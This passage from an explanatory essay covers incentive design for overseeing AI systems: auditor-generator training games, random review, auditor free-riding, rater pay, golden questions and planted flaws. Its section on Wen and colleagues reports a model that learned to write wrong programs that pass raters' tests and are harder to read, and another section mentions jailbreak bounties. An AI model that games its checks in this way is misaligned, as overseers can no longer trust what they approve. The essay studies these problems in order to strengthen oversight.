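At the mixed equilibrium both margins are zero, so neither model is rewarded for staying at its current rate. Suppose alignment is at 60% instead of 50%, with audits at 30%. The auditor's margin is −0.16, so training reduces auditing. With audits below 30%, the generator's margin turns negative and alignment falls. Once alignment drops below 50%, the auditor's margin turns positive and auditing increases, but alignment keeps falling until the audit rate is back above 30%. By then alignment is well below 50%, so the audit rate keeps rising past 30%.

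If each rate changes in proportion to its margin, the two rates circle the equilibrium indefinitely. With simultaneous steps of size $\eta$, the cycle even widens. A suitably scaled distance from the equilibrium grows at each step by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\eta^2(r_A-r_M)(r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}})}$$

With $\eta$ = 0.1 and the numbers above, this is 0.8% per step, so the distance more than doubles in 100 steps. If the two models take turns with small steps, the cycle stays about the same size, but it still doesn't shrink.

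Tsebelis argued that the same equilibrium also arises when players switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff. But Agarwal and colleagues cite later mathematical results showing that, for a broad family of learning algorithms, a mixed equilibrium cannot be both stable and attracting. Developers deploy the generator as it is when training ends, so if training hasn't settled, they may deploy it when audits are rare and alignment is falling.

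### Changing the reward table during training

Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training. Models adapt gradually, so a developer who keeps adjusting the rewards might be able to hold the generator near full alignment with few audits, even though no fixed set of rewards makes that an equilibrium.

In their coding experiment, the developer first assigns a value to each outcome: 1 for a correct program that the auditor doesn't flag, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches, 0.1 for an abstention by the generator, −0.3 for a false alarm, and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses. These values are separate from the training rewards, which come from one of eight reward tables. One table is the default, and the others each change a few of the default's entries, for example to punish missed bugs more heavily.

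A bandit algorithm chooses the table. Such algorithms choose repeatedly between options of unknown value and must balance testing them against using the best one so far. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average value of the outcomes on separate tasks and uses it to update its estimate for the table just used, giving older results less weight. It then draws a random score for each table from a normal distribution centered on the table's estimated value, with a wider spread for tables with little recent data. It uses the table with the highest score in the next round.

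The generator and the auditor both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized coding model. The generator writes a program or abstains. The auditor sees the task and the program, then either abstains or writes a one-line test that a correct program would pass and this one should fail. Training lasts 80 rounds, each with 75 updates to the generator followed by 75 to the auditor.

With changing tables, the share of the generator's programs that were wrong fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on 200 held-out tasks. It ended at 60.8% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, 59.8% with the default table throughout, and 62.2% when the generator trained alone. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the share was 56.75% with changing tables and 84% with the fixed 0-or-1 rewards.

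Much of this improvement came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained generator to attempt every task, 58% of its programs failed on the held-out tasks and 85% on LiveCodeBench. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that the generator became only slightly better at programming, if at all. It did learn when to abstain. On tasks where it would have abstained, 86% of the forced programs failed in the held-out set and 99% on LiveCodeBench. In the held-out set, abstaining therefore avoided about six wrong programs for each correct one given up.

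Even so, its overall pass rate on LiveCodeBench was lower than with the fixed 0-or-1 rewards, and its outcomes were worth less than the untrained model's by the developer's own values. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower value to its more frequent abstentions. Abstaining can lower the value because a caught wrong program is worth more than an abstention. If the auditor catches more than 73% of wrong programs, abstaining lowers the value even when the program would certainly have been wrong.

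### What went wrong with the default table

With the default table, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a direct example of the problem in their theory, in which auditing stops being worthwhile as correct programs become common. However, almost 60% of the generator's samples on held-out tasks were still wrong at the end, so bugs were not scarce, at least on those tasks.

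The default rewards suggest a simpler explanation. The auditor received 0.05 for abstaining on a correct program and 0 for abstaining on a wrong one. It earned 1 for catching a bug, but lost 0.15 for a test that missed a bug, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. An auditor that wrote an invalid test a tenth of the time and whose valid tests caught 30% of bugs would lose about 0.02 per program by writing tests, even if every program had a bug.

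It is also unclear how much the bandit algorithm's choices mattered. Over the 80 rounds, it used each table between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. This is close to switching tables at random, and no baseline did that. Switching also changed the average rewards. Under the default table, abstaining and an uncaught wrong program both earned the generator 0.1, but over the whole run they averaged 0.17 and 0.02. A fixed table with these averages might have achieved part of the same result. However, a fixed reward for abstaining can make a generator abstain far too often. A generator that trained alone, with 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong program, abstained on 97.5% of the held-out samples.

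The generator contributed most of the gain, as shown by pairing generators and auditors from different stages of training. The average value was −0.05 when both models were untrained and 0.21 when both were fully trained. It was 0.18 for the trained generator with the untrained auditor, and 0.09 for the untrained generator with the trained auditor.

In another comparison, changing tables half as often, with twice as much training on each, worked better than the original schedule, and changing them twice as often worked worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the models need time to adapt to each table. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the idea of changing the rewards before the models fully adapt, to keep them away from an equilibrium.

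All of these comparisons use only one training run per method. Coding is also an unusually easy setting for this approach, because tests can show whether a program is wrong.

### Reviewing answers that the auditor did not flag

An auditor that never flags anything hides the generator's flaws from the developer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that a judge examine every flagged answer and a random share $\rho$ of the unflagged ones. If the judge finds a flaw that the auditor missed, the developer can penalize both the generator and the auditor.

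If the judge makes no mistakes and the auditor never flags anything, the generator gains from being aligned when the review rate $\rho$ times the reward gap $r_A - r_M$ exceeds $\Omega$. With $\Omega$ = 0.3 and a review rate of 5%, the gap must exceed 6. If the auditor flags 60% of misaligned answers, the judge sees those and 5% of the rest, or 62% in total, and a gap of about 0.48 is enough.

Random review also restores some of the deterrent effect of penalties. The developer sets $\rho$ in advance, like an inspector who can commit to a checking rate, so a heavier penalty for the generator cannot push the checking rate below $\rho$. A noisy judge weakens this deterrent. If the auditor flags mostly aligned answers, the judge may even punish aligned answers more often than misaligned ones, so the generator gains by giving misaligned answers.

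### Free-riding and pay for vigilance

Adding auditors can make the generator less aligned if a catch by one auditor rewards them all. Suppose every auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ whenever any of them catches a misaligned answer, but loses reward only for its own audits and false alarms. An audit then benefits the auditor only if nobody else audits the same answer. In equilibrium, the chance that at least one auditor checks an answer is still 30%, because the generator's payoffs determine it. But auditors who can leave the work to others need more misaligned answers to make auditing worthwhile. With the payoffs used above, the share of aligned answers falls from 50% with one auditor to 44% with two and 41% with five.

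This free-riding disappears if the developer pays the full amount to each auditor who checked the answer and nothing to the others. Alignment then returns to 50%, but the developer sometimes pays several times for the same catch. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the judge only when a minimum number of auditors flag an answer, and rewarding flags that contribute to a correct verdict. They acknowledge that defining which flags contribute may be hard. Auditors who see each other's flags can also set off a cascade of false alarms.

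Adding generators does not cause the same problem if they act independently. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes a model with several uncoordinated inspectors, in which adding or removing inspected parties does not change any one party's best strategy.

Auditors may also leave the market if they earn less when companies behave well. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that check AI companies for a government. With bounty incentives, the government pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior. With vigilant incentives, it pays them unless they miss unsafe behavior. Bova and colleagues find that bounties destabilize the market, while vigilant incentives can keep it healthy because companies respond to how likely regulators are to catch them.

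Vigilant pay and bounty pay can offer the same reward for a single audit. Suppose the payment is 1 and an audit costs 0.2, and leave aside fines for false alarms. Under either scheme, a regulator earns 1 more by catching unsafe behavior than by missing it. But if auditing 30% of the time deters all unsafe behavior, the regulator earns 0.94 per company under vigilant pay and loses 0.06 under bounty pay. If it audits slightly less and every company becomes unsafe, it earns about 0.24 under either scheme. So if a regulator can commit to an audit rate, vigilant pay gives it a reason to deter unsafe behavior, while bounty pay gives it a reason to allow it.

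Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments unless unsafe AI would do great harm to others, because such payments could lead to overregulation. Unlike a bounty, vigilant pay also requires someone to find the flaws that a regulator missed.

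## Paying people to find flaws

The last two sections treated evaluators as agents who know their own costs and odds. Human raters are less predictable. Some check carefully even for a flat fee, and others earn less than they could because they trust an AI's advice too much. The pay rule still determines how much a rater gains or loses by being careful.

### What common pay rules reward

Suppose a rater values their time at \$18 an hour. The \$3 search in the running example then takes ten minutes, while reading and approving a program takes one minute.

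A rater paid by the hour neither loses nor gains money by searching for flaws. If the employer also requires 20 program reviews an hour, the rater has three minutes for each and cannot do the ten-minute search.

Raters who are paid a fixed fee per program earn less per hour the longer they search for flaws. At \$3.30 per program, a rater who spends eleven minutes reading and searching earns \$18 an hour, while one who approves after a minute earns \$198. A fee per session has the same effect if raters set their own pace. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) estimated that a session would take an hour and paid raters \$15 for it, so anyone who finished in half the time earned twice as much per hour.

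Fees per item also underpay raters for the hardest items, which are often the ones where a developer most needs a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), raters checked about 25 sentences an hour when given a full set of AI-written sentences. Later groups checked only the sentences an AI fact-checker was less sure about, and managed about 14 an hour, though most of these groups also had material from the AI to read. A fee per sentence based on the first pace would have paid them 44% less per hour.

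Another option is to pay a rater for agreeing with a second rater. If the second rater approves everything unread, the first agrees 100% of the time by doing the same and only 97% of the time by searching. If the second rater does search, and the two find flaws independently, searching raises the chance of agreement by

$$qd(2d-1)$$

where $q$ is again the prevalence of flaws and $d$ the chance that a search finds one. In the running example this is 0.6 percentage points, so the bonus for agreement has to reach \$500 to cover a \$3 search, compared with \$100 for a correct verdict. If $d$ is below 50%, searching makes agreement less likely even though the other rater also searches. The rule works better if both raters tend to notice the same flaws, but then the second rater adds little.

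If the developer knows the right answers, for instance because some items are test questions, it can pay for correct verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid \$3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and \$1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, raters also stated their confidence. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned \$9 and a wrong one \$1. At 75%, a correct verdict earned \$4 and a wrong one \$2. Answering "unsure" earned \$2. A rater whose verdict is right with probability $p$ expects $1+8p$ dollars by claiming full confidence and $2+2p$ by claiming 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever $p$ is above one sixth, so a rater who only wants money should always claim to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

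### Pay and quality in online work

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, ran two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one, workers put traffic-camera images in chronological order for different rates of pay. Those who earned more per task did more tasks, but their work was no more accurate. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring: people who were paid more thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. In the other experiment, workers solved word puzzles, and paying them by quota produced better work for less money than paying a piece rate.

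The result on pay rates fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a higher flat fee gives raters no reason to search for flaws. A developer who raises the fee can expect more judgments, but not necessarily better ones.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for good work on several tasks, including proofreading, which is a search for flaws. Bonuses improved the proofreading if they were large enough for workers to notice, and the exact standard workers had to reach mattered little. On other tasks, bonuses didn't help. The researchers conclude that bonuses help only when a task is effort-responsive, meaning that trying harder produces better work. In the notation used here, $d$ has to rise with effort, so a bonus cannot help a rater who lacks the knowledge to recognize a flaw.

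*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on pay. In one experiment it cites, people whose pay depended on performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people who received rewards at random. In another, workers with a financial incentive judged more accurately when they were also prompted to consider what their peers would answer. Pay also affects who takes part, at least in online contests. A change in quality after a change in pay may therefore come from different people doing the work, unless the experimenter assigns people to pay rules at random.

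### What raters miss under time limits

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes flaws harder to find by having raters judge answers that a small model gave before and after the training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of answers to this kind of question and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies.

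| Task | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were correct only slightly more often. In the first row, raters gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time and earned about \$2.12 per question, less than the \$2.25 they would have earned on average by tossing a coin.

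The raters tried as hard after the model was trained as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But in programming, the share of wrong outputs they caught fell from about 70% to 52%. If the cost of searching and the prevalence of wrong outputs stay the same, this raises the threshold bounty by 35%.

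The programming experiment shows how a generator can learn to get past a particular way of checking. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the generator for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The trained model's wrong programs could then pass all three to five tests that raters wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so raters had to depend on their tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model on true correctness, its wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

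*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes how far these results apply to normal training. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to hack, may explain much of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence there for the original claims. The table is still a useful measure of what time-limited raters approve when a model has learned to look right, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model.

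### Checking an answer the AI has already given

More time does not necessarily solve the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

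GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants reached the right verdict 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them, not a statistically significant difference. They could have done about as well by accepting every answer and skipping roughly 16 hours of research, so a bonus for correct verdicts would not have made that research worthwhile.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some of this increase is reasonable, since failing to find an error is a reason to trust an answer more. But a rater who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers, because searches that find the error should lower confidence (measured in log odds) by more than searches that find nothing raise it. Participants did move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their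 research was somewhat informative. But they seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing against the answer. One participant, who had researched a wrong answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

The research questions were of limited help. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. In the first of two waves of participants, those who had the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't, but the second wave showed no such difference.

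Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On the factual questions, conversations that led to a right answer were shorter (4.5 turns) than those that led to a wrong one (5.6 turns). They suggest that participants answered what they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer for the rest. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone finding an error in the chatbot's answers, and it provides less oversight as models come to know more than their raters.

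### Paying raters to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues argue that raters can have a financial reason to accept AI advice too often. Suppose that a correct answer earns the rater $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and working out the answer independently costs $\lambda$ in effort. The AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the rater with probability $P_H$. The rater does at least as well by accepting the AI's advice when

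$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

If a rater earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of answering without advice at 1.5 pence, that effort is worthwhile only if it raises their accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. A rater who would be right 75% of the time alone will therefore accept advice that is right only half the time, even if they know both probabilities exactly.

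The proposed remedy is to pay a bonus $\theta$ to raters who choose to work out the answer and get it right. The distortion disappears if $\theta = \lambda/P_H$, which is 2 pence in this example.

To test this, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, and could either accept the label or choose one themselves. A third earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen the label themselves. The last third earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

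| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label much less often. The size of the drop is uncertain because Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose choices varied less, such as those who almost never accepted. They also report reliance separately for images where people do better, where the AI does better and where the two are about equal. Average reliance across these three groups, weighted equally, is 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

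Some participants also pretended to work independently. With the fixed bonus, participants chose to solve the image themselves but then submitted the AI's label at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but several participants said they did it for the money.

The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker. The overall gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but Holstein and colleagues report 5.04. Their weighted test therefore probably overstates the certainty of this gain, and of the larger gain on images where people usually beat the AI. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted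 bonus, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one.

For raters of AI outputs, the more dependable result is that a small bonus can change whether people take an AI's advice. If the bonus is paid only when the AI is unsure, raters earn nothing extra for checking answers that are confidently wrong, which is a drawback when the aim is to find flaws.

### How AI assistance changes a rater's search

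An AI assistant can reduce the effort of searching, but it can also make it easier for raters to skip the search. Jain and colleagues separated these effects by varying what raters saw from an AI fact-checker. The raters judged the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and majority votes of raters 71.3%.

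Ten groups of about 72 raters each then judged the low-confidence sentences. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Only the group that saw search results with selected quotations was clearly more accurate than the unassisted group (73.3% against 69.3%). It did better than the unassisted group when the fact-checker's verdict, which the raters couldn't see, was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when the verdict was wrong.

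Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were correct about 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing raters search results without selected quotations made no difference, nor did showing them two opposing arguments. The assistant that helped did part of the search and left the judgment to the rater.

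Using the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident, and a majority vote of unassisted raters otherwise, raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. Giving those raters the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

The benefit of assistance did not last. In a later round with more practiced raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only once, with new raters, may therefore keep using it after it starts to make raters less accurate.

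Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in a wider set of tasks, including judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. They took the most common answer from three raters for each of 3,957 questions. One form of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons. The other split the question into parts and filled in the ones the AI was confident about.

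| | Unassisted | Candidate answers | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Seeing alternatives did not help much. On the lie-detection task, when the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. When the AI split questions into parts, it often left raters nothing to fill in. This happened in 86.5% of sessions on a set of questions about different cultures.

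Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. In two of the eight datasets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the AI had when it answered alone. The drop still matters for pay, because if the developer pays raters by their overall accuracy, the assistant that splits up questions looks like an improvement even though raters add less to the AI's own answers. Paying extra for corrections of the AI's errors would reward that contribution, if the developer can confirm the corrections.

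Human raters may also use AI themselves. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) examined 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A detection tool had labeled 21% of them as AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models. At another conference, ICML 2026, a check with hidden watermarks flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking a ban on language models that their reviewers had explicitly accepted. The true rate may be higher, because the check catches only some violations.

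Peer reviewers have different incentives from paid raters, but both save time by having a model look for flaws. Paying raters to agree with each other could make this worse. Baumann and colleagues found that scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, so raters who secretly use AI may agree with each other more than raters who do their own work.

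### Paying per flaw

Some AI developers offer bounties to outsiders who find flaws. OpenAI opened a bounty program in April 2023, with payments from \$200 to \$20,000. It covered security flaws in OpenAI's systems and excluded the content of its models' answers, so reporting a wrong or harmful answer earned nothing.

Anthropic has paid people to find one narrow kind of flaw, the universal jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that offered up to \$15,000. Its 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on a later version of the system. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.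 Anthropic paid out \$55,000, or about \$15 an hour on average, though nearly all the participants earned nothing.

This kind of bounty works because the developer can define the flaw in advance and check each claim against a fixed list of questions. Raters of ordinary outputs could also earn bounties for finding a test that an output fails or a quotation that contradicts an answer, but it would be harder to reward a complaint that an essay is badly argued. The prize in the first program may have gone unclaimed because the system was strong or because few people tried, but the estimate of 3,000 hours makes the second explanation less likely.

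When reports become easy to write, a bounty can attract a larger share of false ones, as happened to the curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. The project had run a bounty since 2019 and, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, paid over \$100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that were real had once been above 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025 as machine-written reports arrived, so volunteers had to read more than 20 reports for each real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

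This is the problem described earlier, where people flag everything without reading it, and here false reports carry no fine. Ending the bounty removes the reason to send false reports, but it also ends the pay for people who search honestly. Developers who pay their own raters have more options, because they know who the raters are and can deduct money for false alarms from a base fee.

The ERROR project, based at the University of Bern, pays people to look for errors in published research papers. As its co-founder Malte Elson described it in *Nature* in 2024, a reviewer earns a base fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a bonus for any errors, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. Unlike a pure bounty, the base fee pays reviewers for a careful search even if they find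 nothing, and it would do the same for people checking long AI outputs that take hours to review. ERROR's rate of finding errors is less applicable to AI outputs, because authors have to agree to the review and those who expect trouble can decline. The project also has no comparison group without bonuses, so there is no way to tell how much the bonuses add.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

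Paying auditors to find flaws may not help if they depend on the party they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid these auditors directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. For a randomly selected group of plants, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

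Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported values were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much each one contributed.

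The closest parallel is an AI company that chooses and pays the firm that evaluates its model before release. A firm that reports many flaws may lose the next contract, even if this one pays it for accuracy. The parallel is weaker for raters whose judgments train a model, since the developer usually wants to know about the flaws. It still applies within a company if the team that built the model also selects the raters and decides whether to rehire them. A random sample of the work can be rechecked here too, but this costs more than remeasuring a chimney with the same instruments, because a second rater given the same ten minutes may miss the same bug.

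## Known-answer questions, planted flaws and estimates of what was missed

A developer can check an evaluator's work by mixing in items whose answers are already known, instead of having a second evaluator recheck it. Crowdsourcing platforms have long used such items, which they usually call golden questions.

### A bonus that depends on golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this arrangement for annotators who compare pairs of AI answers. The annotator learns the pay rule and then chooses a commitment level that the company never sees. In one version, commitment is the share of questions the annotator answers with care, and the annotator guesses at random on the rest. The company estimates this level from the answers to $n$ golden questions and adds a bonus to the base pay if the estimate reaches a threshold.

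Evaluators can search just enough to be likely to reach the threshold. Suppose that 20 of the 100 programs in a batch contain a bug the developer knows about, and that finding at least 6 of them earns a \$500 bonus. As in the running example, a search costs \$3 and finds 60% of bugs. An evaluator who searches every program gets the bonus 99.8% of the time and keeps \$199 on average after costs. One who skips each program with probability one in five still gets it 97% of the time and keeps \$244 on average. The developer can raise the threshold, but then evaluators who search everything will sometimes lose the bonus through bad luck, and those who dislike risk will want higher pay.

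Adding golden questions helps only slowly. Suppose that each golden answer gets a score that varies around the annotator's commitment level $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 1. If $\tau$ is the threshold and $W_b$ the value of the bonus, one more unit of commitment raises the expected bonus at a rate of

$$W_b\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

The gain from adding a little commitment follows a bell curve centered on the threshold, which gets taller and narrower as the number of golden questions, $n$, grows. Annotators add commitment until this gain only just makes up for the extra effort, so a more accurate test lets them settle closer to the threshold. Suppose the bonus would just compensate an annotator for the effort of one unit of commitment. With 100 golden questions, the annotator settles 0.17 above the threshold and fails 4.8% of the time. With 400, staying at 0.17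 would reduce failures to 0.04%, but the annotator does better by easing off to 0.10 and failing 2.1% of the time.

If annotators' commitment were fixed, the chance of a wrong result would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, $n$. Liu and colleagues prove that when annotators are strategic, the company's loss relative to observing commitment directly shrinks only at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Going from 100 to 400 golden questions therefore cuts this loss by a factor of about 2.3.

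*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, finds that pay proportional to the results does better, with the loss shrinking at a rate of order $1/n$. No other pay rule has a faster rate. In the batch of 100 programs, any payment above \$25 for each known bug found would make every search worthwhile, so skipping a fifth of them would no longer be profitable. The first paper still recommends the threshold because a threshold gives the company clearer control over the level of commitment.

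The slow rate also depends on annotators being able to adjust their effort in small steps. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites an earlier result that the loss from a threshold bonus shrinks exponentially when people choose between a few fixed levels of effort. For example, an evaluator who had to search either all 100 programs or none would search all of them for the \$500.

### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues say that golden questions should have highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary questions.

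The answer key needs to be certain because a careful annotator can disagree with an uncertain one. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many ordinary comparisons an expert would have to recheck to tell a careful annotator from a less careful one. For three of four preference datasets, the number was 100 to 500, even under optimistic assumptions, because most of the pairs were close calls. That is 10% to 50% of a week's work for an annotator who judges 1,000 pairs a week.

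The companion paper therefore proposes giving annotators some questions twice and checking whether their answers match. This needs no answer key, and it works if careless annotators answer at random. But it is poorly suited to flaw-finding, because an evaluator who approves everything without reading it will also give matching answers.

Golden questions need the same format as ordinary ones because annotators who recognize them can work carefully on those and neglect the rest. To satisfy both criteria, Liu and colleagues select the questions in the ordinary data on which a reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference for over 90% of the tenth of examples on which it was most confident. Experts can then check the selection.

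They tested the second criterion with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each annotator answered nine questions that asked which of two AI answers was safer. Two of the nine were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like the others. For the other 45, they contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 2".

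| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, both golden right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good annotators from worse ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the obvious ones. That 4-point gap is about 0.3 questions out of seven, in groups of 45, so it is weak evidence that disguising the questions helps. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Two golden questions are very few, since someone who answers by tossing a coin gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred.

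### Planting flaws to make searching worthwhile

Ordinary outputs with known answers make poor golden questions when flaws are rare. If 5% of outputs are flawed, 36% of random sets of 20 outputs contain no flaw, and an evaluator who approves everything gets a perfect score on those sets. The developer can instead plant flaws, for example by changing one line of a working program.

Planting also makes it more likely that a search finds something. If the developer plants flaws in a random 20% of outputs, prevalence rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%. The bounty needed to cover a \$3 search then falls from \$100 to about \$21:

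| Outputs with a planted flaw | Prevalence | Bounty needed | Search cost per unplanted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | \$100 | \$3.00 |
| 5% | 9.75% | \$51 | \$3.16 |
| 20% | 24% | \$21 | \$3.75 |
| 50% | 52.5% | \$10 | \$6.00 |

Planting flaws raises the developer's total bill. Evaluators collect the smaller bounty more often, which cancels the saving, and some of their searches now go to outputs the developer has spoiled on purpose. But planting makes searching worthwhile when the bounty is capped. With a \$50 cap, evaluators would not search at 5% prevalence, but they would if the developer planted flaws in a little over 5% of outputs. The fine needed to deter blind flagging rises only from \$5.26 to \$6.58.

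The developer can also pay only for planted flaws. At a planting rate of 20%, the bounty then has to be \$25, and nobody has to confirm claims about real flaws before paying. Evaluators still have to look for both kinds, as long as they can't tell planted flaws from real ones.

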